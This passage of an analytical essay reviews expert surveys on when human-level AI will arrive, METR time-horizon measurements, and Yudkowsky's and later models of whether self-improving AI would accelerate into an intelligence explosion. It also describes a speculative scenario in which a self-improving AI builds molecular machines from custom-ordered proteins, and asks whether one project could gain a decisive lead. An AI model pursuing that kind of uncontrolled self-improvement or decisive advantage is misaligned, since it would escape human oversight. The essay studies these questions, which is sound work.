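About two thirds of the respondents (115 of 170) came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted. AGI attendees made up 42% of respondents, and 46% of them thought that whole brain emulation might be one of the main routes to HLMI, while nobody in TOP100 did. Another respondent, J. Mark Bishop, suspected "an over-optimistic bias" unless the sample came from a broad range of engineers and technologists working in AI.

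The other groups allow a rough test of Bishop's claim. The even-chance dates from TOP100 and EETN, whose members mostly do technical work, were ten years later than the AGI group's. On this evidence, Bishop was right about the direction of the bias, but it was fairly small compared with the range of individual answers, which spanned centuries.

However, the test only works if the people who replied were like those who didn't. Muehlhauser considered TOP100 the exception among badly sampled surveys, and it was a sensible group to ask. But 71 of the 100 didn't answer, and in principle their answers could have moved the group's median to any date. Hubert Dreyfus, who had been a keynote speaker at the PT-AI conference, refused to take part. He called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time, and wrote that discussing imminent superintelligence "shows no understanding of the failure of all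 work in AI". If many others stayed silent for the same reason, the published dates are too early.

Müller and Bostrom responded by picking 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressing them by personal email. Only three answered. The one from PT-AI gave later dates than that group's median. The two from TOP100 gave much earlier dates than their group's, with an average of 2025 for a 50% chance of HLMI. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they had found no support for the worry about non-respondents, but admitted that the sample was too small for confidence. Three answers show almost nothing, because the 25 people who still didn't reply are the ones most likely to share Dreyfus's opinion.

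Two smaller surveys from 2011 had even narrower samples. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel questioned 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference, on paper and without anonymity. The median respondent gave an even chance of AI passing a third-grade school exam by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-quality research by 2045. Sandberg and Bostrom got 35 replies at a 2011 conference on machine intelligence, where they asked nearly the same question about dates as the Müller–Bostrom survey. The median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 2028, 2050 and 2150, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*. The even-chance dates in all three surveys fall between 2040 and 2050, but this is weak confirmation because the surveys drew partly on the same circle of people.

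### Hanson's question

The answers to Hanson's question, how much of the distance to human level a field had covered in 20 years, imply a much longer wait. Hanson, who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, first asked researchers this in 2012, when he returned to an AI conference. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that the areas he knew best had covered 5–10% of the distance, with no noticeable acceleration. A few veterans at the conference roughly agreed, and he kept asking other experts until 2017.

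If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the whole journey takes 20/f years, of which 20 have already passed:

years left = 20/f − 20

| Field | Expert | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie | 20% | 80 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan | 10% | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell | 5% | 380 |
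| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar | Less than 1% | More than 1,980 |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* did this calculation for about 15 of Hanson's experts and got a median of 372 years from 2020. Müller and Bostrom's respondents expected an even chance of HLMI within about 30 years.

Most of this difference depends on assuming a constant pace. Suppose a field covers 5% of the distance in 20 years and then doubles its pace every 20 years. It covers another 10%, then 20%, then 40%, reaching 75% after 60 more years, and finishes about six years later. The wait after the first 20 years is then about 66 years, compared with 380 at a constant pace.

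Estimates also vary with experience. In a 2016 survey, machine learning researchers answered a similar question, and their answers implied a median wait of 36 years from 2020, the same as when they were asked for a date directly. Answers from those with less than 10 years in their field implied 24 years, while answers from the eight with at least 20 years implied 142. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, so that veterans were averaging it with many slower years, or that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. For language, at least, the assumption of a constant pace was badly wrong. Cardie's answer in 2013 implied human-level performance in about 2093, but language models already translate and summarize about as well as many people do.

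### Later surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025), reports a much larger survey that did not depend on a few conferences. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers responded, all of whom had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. The survey kept the name HLMI but defined it more demandingly: unaided machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had been 2061 in a 2016 survey and 2060 in a 2022 survey, so it came 13 years closer in the year after ChatGPT's release.

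Other participants forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. They gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, which is 69 years later than the 50% date for every task. The gap is surprising because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it, but one possibility is that the occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and a request to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over.

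Smaller changes in wording also had large effects. People asked to name the year for a given probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Müller and Bostrom had used only the first wording. If the effect was as strong in 2013, the second wording would have moved their pooled median from 2040 to about 2067, a much bigger change than the one from polling too many AGI enthusiasts.

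The 2023 median estimates for superintelligence were a 10% chance of vastly better AI within 2 years of HLMI and a 60% chance within 30 years. Both match the PT-AI group's answers, but the 30-year figure is lower than the earlier pooled median of 75%.

Some of the 2023 forecasts already look too conservative. The researchers gave 33 of 39 specific tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, but they gave lower odds to solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and the Lean-checked proof that Alpöge found with Claude came in November 2026, three years after the survey.

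*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a newer survey, from April and May 2026, that excluded physical work. It asked about an AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and the median date if that happens is 2050. This condition makes the date earlier, just as leaving out the "never" answers does. When the 20% chance of no agreement by 2100 is included, the even-chance date is in the late 2050s.

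People who follow AI forecasting closely give much earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who entered its 2025 forecasting survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. These forecasters are self-selected enthusiasts, much like the AGI group in 2012. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had predicted too little progress, superforecasters even less, and company leaders slightly too much. This is a reason to move the experts' dates earlier, though errors over 18 months don't show by how much.

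### HLMI and the AI of 2026

The best-known measure of current progress is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These models usually match or beat skilled humans on METR's coding and optimization tasks.

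The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon between 12 and 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

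METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with a project. This missing context is the bigger problem for HLMI. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with data on work inside two AI companies. For an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

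Models are also weaker at judgment. METR had them design new tests for AI, but its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models are improving here too, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

HLMI hasn't arrived on an ordinary reading of "most human professions". AI does much of the checkable work in a few professions extremely well, but many jobs involve physical work or years of context that METR's tests don't cover. The answer is less clear on a looser reading. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have specified what "most" meant, and whether they were counting professions or the jobs that most people do. Bishop pointed out that having a separate machine for each profession is very different from having one machine that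 can do them all. One anonymous respondent wondered in 2013 whether specialized systems had already reached the target, depending on how finely one divides the professions.

A single outcome couldn't refute these forecasts, even if HLMI were perfectly defined. The pooled median date for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2022, and it didn't arrive by then. A forecaster who had said 10% gave that outcome a 90% probability, and one who had said 1% gave it 99%, so the outcome favors the second forecaster by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. Someone who held the pooled medians and learned only that HLMI hadn't arrived by the end of 2022 should have lowered their chance of HLMI by 2040 from 50% to (50 − 10)/90, or about 44%.

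The 50% forecast for 2040 is even harder to fault, since it treats both outcomes as equally likely. People usually check a forecaster's 50% forecasts by collecting many of them and seeing whether about half come true. Müller and Bostrom had 170 respondents, but all of them were forecasting the same event. The 90% forecast for 2075 is easier to fault. If HLMI doesn't exist by then, a forecaster who said 90% will have given that outcome a 10% chance, a fifth of what a forecaster who said 50% gave it.

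## Yudkowsky's analysis of whether self-improving AI would accelerate

Müller and Bostrom asked people how soon superintelligence would follow HLMI, but did not ask for their reasons. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to work out what the answer depends on. Good had thought it obvious that an AI able to design better AIs would set off an explosion, but Yudkowsky thought this depended on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Progress speeds up if the AI gets smarter faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find, and slows down otherwise.

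MIRI announced the 93-page report in *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013), describing its topic as one of the open problems in MIRI's research program. Yudkowsky thought the returns were probably large enough for an explosion, but he had reached this view by informal argument and wanted researchers to test it with explicit growth curves.

### The Chicago pile and the three cases

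Yudkowsky started with a simpler process that can sustain itself, the nuclear chain reaction. In December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi tested a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces in this way. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

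Fermi's team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in small steps. After each step the neutron level rose and then leveled off, until k reached 1.0006 and the level kept climbing. It doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from the breakdown of fission products. The other, "prompt" neutrons had a k of only 0.9946 on their own. With a prompt k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same growth would have taken about 1.4 seconds. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on both k and how long each round takes. Similarly, an AI gets returns quickly from rewriting its own code but has to wait years for them if it needs a new chip factory.

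Yudkowsky then described three cases for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Many problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so an AI's gains might grow only with the logarithm of the work it puts in. Suppose 100 units of work yield ln(100) = 4.61 units of improvement. The AI can now do 104.61 units of work, which yield ln(104.61) = 4.65. Reinvesting the gains has raised the improvement by about 1%, and further rounds add almost nothing, since the third also yields 4.65 to two decimal places.

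In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy has behaved like this for decades, as people reinvest their discoveries and output grows roughly exponentially. Any single AI would be a tiny part of that economy, so most progress in AI would come from outside that AI. Growth would speed up gradually as AIs took over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson hadn't confirmed that the summary was fair.

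In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 and each round is quick. People have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves larger, faster or better-designed brains. An AI could do all of this, so Yudkowsky thought human history would be a poor guide to its growth.

### Past growth or its causes

Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why his graph of Moore's law continued at the same pace even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky disagreed. He argued that engineers make chips improve, so faster engineers should make them improve faster. If computing speed doubles in 18 months and the researchers themselves run on computers, the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and speeds reach infinity after 36 months. Yudkowsky didn't believe this figure, but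 he did think that progress would accelerate.

Economists call this kind of objection the Lucas critique. A past trend is a safe guide only while its causes stay the same. In 1976 Robert Lucas pointed out that a well-known trade-off between inflation and unemployment had shifted when the US Federal Reserve changed its policy, because the trade-off depended on what people expected the Fed to do.

Hanson drew nearly the opposite lesson in his 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky. He thought it was far too easy to invent new theories about distant events, and that people should rely on ideas that had already worked for familiar ones. So he took the outside view and looked at past jumps in growth, which he listed as animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He concluded that another jump might be due within a century, and that the economy might then double every week to month.

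Yudkowsky objected that the outside view works best when the new case closely resembles the old ones, as this year's Christmas shopping resembles last year's. For AI, everyone seemed to choose different past cases. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and an online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true. Hanson's forecast was also very precise for a forecast based on four events. But Hanson also had a point, because nobody in 2013 could measure most of the quantities in Yudkowsky's causal story.

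### What evolution can show

Yudkowsky's main evidence that AI self-improvement would not fizzle out was human evolution. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so the extra intelligence didn't require a hundredfold increase in hardware. He thought most of the difference in intelligence came from better algorithms.

He also argued that the growth of the brain was a sign of rising returns on brain size. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could go to the immune system instead. Evolution tends to balance the two until an extra unit of energy is worth about the same in either. If a mutation then lets the brain do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking is worth little, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere. Hominid brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.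 Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox. For example, more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting, because each unit of electricity buys more light.

If AI works similarly, better software makes extra hardware more useful, and extra hardware makes better software more useful. But natural selection favors traits that lead to more offspring, and intelligence could have become more valuable for winning mates even while each addition to the brain improved thinking less. Yudkowsky acknowledged that sexual selection can inflate the rewards in this way, and that we can infer very little from the fourfold increase about how large the returns were.

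His other evolutionary argument was that getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Stronger selection for intelligence could have offset some increase in difficulty, but only up to a point. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of N, and spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. For s = 3% and N = 500,000, that is a 6% chance and 875 generations. If the benefit were a hundred times smaller, the chance would be 0.06% and the time 87,500 generations, and evolution would nearly stop.

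Language complicates the comparison with chimpanzees. It let people pass on what they had learned, so knowledge built up over generations, and a species can't gain that ability twice. Yudkowsky accepted that humans had crossed some one-time thresholds like this, but he doubted that such a young species had already crossed all the big ones. For example, people still can't copy a skill from one brain to another.

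### Speed and numbers

Yudkowsky expected better-designed minds to be the best use of a given amount of computing power, followed by larger or faster minds. He thought having more minds would help least.

Nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so Yudkowsky considered a millionfold speedup physically possible. A mind that fast would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, but it would still have to wait for experiments. He pointed out that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers limit the pace of work more than equipment does. Astronomy and particle physics are different, because scientists there schedule every minute of machine time.

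In his fast scenario, an AI that has already improved itself avoids the wait by using biology. It works out how to predict the shapes of proteins, orders custom proteins from laboratories, and uses them to build molecular machines and faster computers. But AlphaFold, which largely solved the protein problem in 2020, was a specialized system that hadn't improved itself. Yudkowsky had thought molecular nanotechnology was likely to follow very soon after a solution, and six years later it hasn't. A superintelligence might have done more with AlphaFold than people have, but solving the problem turned out to be a poor marker of how far a takeoff had progressed.

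Yudkowsky illustrated how little adding more people can help with a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of over 50,000 people who voted on their moves. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, and admitted this weakened the evidence substantially. He also thought that science had progressed no faster from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970, despite a huge increase in the number of scientists. He mostly blamed this on human institutions, which AIs wouldn't necessarily share. But if the cause is that discoveries get harder, AIs doing research will have the same problem.

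### Toward a formal model

Yudkowsky proposed three steps for settling such disagreements:

1. Turn each person's position into explicit growth curves, and state which curves past observations rule out.
2. Put the positions into a common framework, so that people can see which assumptions lead to which outcomes.
3. Start from a wide range of possible curves, favor the simple ones, update on the historical evidence and see what the remaining curves predict.

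Yudkowsky expected this analysis to answer at most a few yes-or-no questions, and probably not to give a date for an intelligence explosion. Too many unknowns affect the date, and he summed up his view as "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" His median estimate was 45 years earlier than Shulman's, or about 2038 if Shulman's was still 2083.

Later researchers made part of the question measurable with a number called r, the returns to research effort. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses it alongside Yudkowsky's returns on cognitive reinvestment. In the simplest version, the level of software S depends on the total research effort so far, E:

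S = E^r

To double S, researchers have to multiply E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last. If AIs do all the research and their effort is proportional to S, they also work twice as fast after each doubling. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. For r = 2 this is 0.71. If the first doubling took a year, all later ones would fit into the next two and a half years, though physical limits would stop the process well before it reached infinity. For r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. For r = 1, they keep coming at a steady rate.

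The formula also reveals a weakness in Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument. He thought the fossil record was consistent with linear returns, with stronger selection explaining any apparent acceleration. Linear returns correspond to r = 1, which gives steady exponential growth but no acceleration. An explosion would require the ability to do AI research to rise faster than intelligence did in the fossil record, which is possible but can't be established from fossils.

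### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad considers an intelligence explosion very unlikely. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he argued that defenders of the idea need extraordinary evidence, because they assume that growth will keep accelerating until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compared research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research produced over 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad thought that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

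Yudkowsky's report contains a partial reply, which is that how hard an idea is to find depends partly on the process searching for it. Evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times, because half-finished versions are useless, but human engineers find wheels easy.

An explosion can happen even if ideas get harder to find, as long as r stays above 1. Thorstad's own example of Moore's law illustrates this. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so keeping up the same pace took about 18 times the effort, or a little over 4 doublings. At one doubling every two years, chips went through about 21 doublings in the same period, which implies an r of about 5. However, the effort included spending on equipment as well as researchers, and a software loop with a fixed supply of computers would get lower returns.

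Thorstad's argument about how long the growth would have to last is stronger. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then, and we can't work it out from past data.

He also argued that one slow component can hold back a whole process. If AI speeds up 90% of the work and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. This limit rises if AI learns to do more of the remaining tasks, reaching a hundred times when AI speeds up 99% of the work.

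Tadepalli (2026) built a model around this point in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The benchmark model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli considered this implausible and split progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much work it gets from each unit of computing power. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. The tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck if capability lags, and a fixed stock of computers has to cover more and more tasks if efficiency lags.

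### Estimates of r

Tadepalli estimated that AI's efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these growth rates gives an r of 0.92/0.86 = 1.07 for efficiency. The r for capability was 3.45, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are so uncertain.

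Tadepalli also collected earlier estimates by Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill. The last column shows the result of applying the formula above to each central estimate.

| Estimate | Area | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.89 |
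| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.87 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 0.72 |

Most of these estimates favor acceleration, but only the language-model estimate has an uncertainty range entirely above 1. They also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. Chan and colleagues point out that some of the gains credited to software may have come from that growth, in which case the true r is lower.

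The choice of what to measure matters just as much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that software improvements alone make training about six times as efficient each year. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, this would give an r of about 2.1. But Tadepalli gives more weight to the cost of running AI than of training it, because running costs determine how many automated researchers a company can afford.

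Chan and colleagues set r at about 1.4, an average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates. They calculated that if AI did all the research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, provided r stayed the same and no other bottleneck appeared. Their figures imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's observation that science scales badly with the number of researchers. With the same r, a tenfold rise would take just under two years if doubling the researchers doubled the pace, and nearly four if it raised the pace by only 41%.

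### Computing power and AI's share of the work

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to run automated researchers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. They found that it can in their baseline model, but hardly can in a second model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. In the second model, extra researchers would mostly be waiting for computing power.

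More efficient software doesn't solve this by itself. It reduces the computing power a given experiment needs, but it also makes the best models more powerful for the same amount of computing power, so a realistic test may need as much as ever. Small experiments would help if they reliably predicted what works at large scale, but Chan and colleagues think there is too little data to know whether they do.

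Computing power has also driven much of AI's recent progress directly. Tadepalli cites a 2025 estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizons and growing computing power for the other 54%. On that estimate, a feedback loop driven by software alone would have to make up for the lost 54% before AI improved faster than it does now.

AI already does much of the work of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. But they judge that the productivity gains aren't yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

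### One AI or a whole economy

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about who would benefit from the growth, and they argued about it again in person in 2011. Hanson expected improvements to spread across the whole economy, just as discoveries made in one country soon reach others. He argued that a company with a better algorithm could usually earn more by selling it widely than by keeping it. Yudkowsky thought that one project might pull ahead, because AI designs could be too different to share improvements and the leading projects might keep their work secret. With high enough returns, even a seven-day lead could become decisive. But he admitted that sharing code had sped up progress in computer chess and moved somewhat toward Hanson's view.

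So far knowledge has spread quickly. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones. But if progress became ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Hanson's picture would then depend on followers automating their own research in time to keep up.

Growth that spreads widely could also be very fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by people. It predicts that once the two totals are similar, a century's worth of technological progress will happen in less than ten years, even if no single AI gets ahead of the others.
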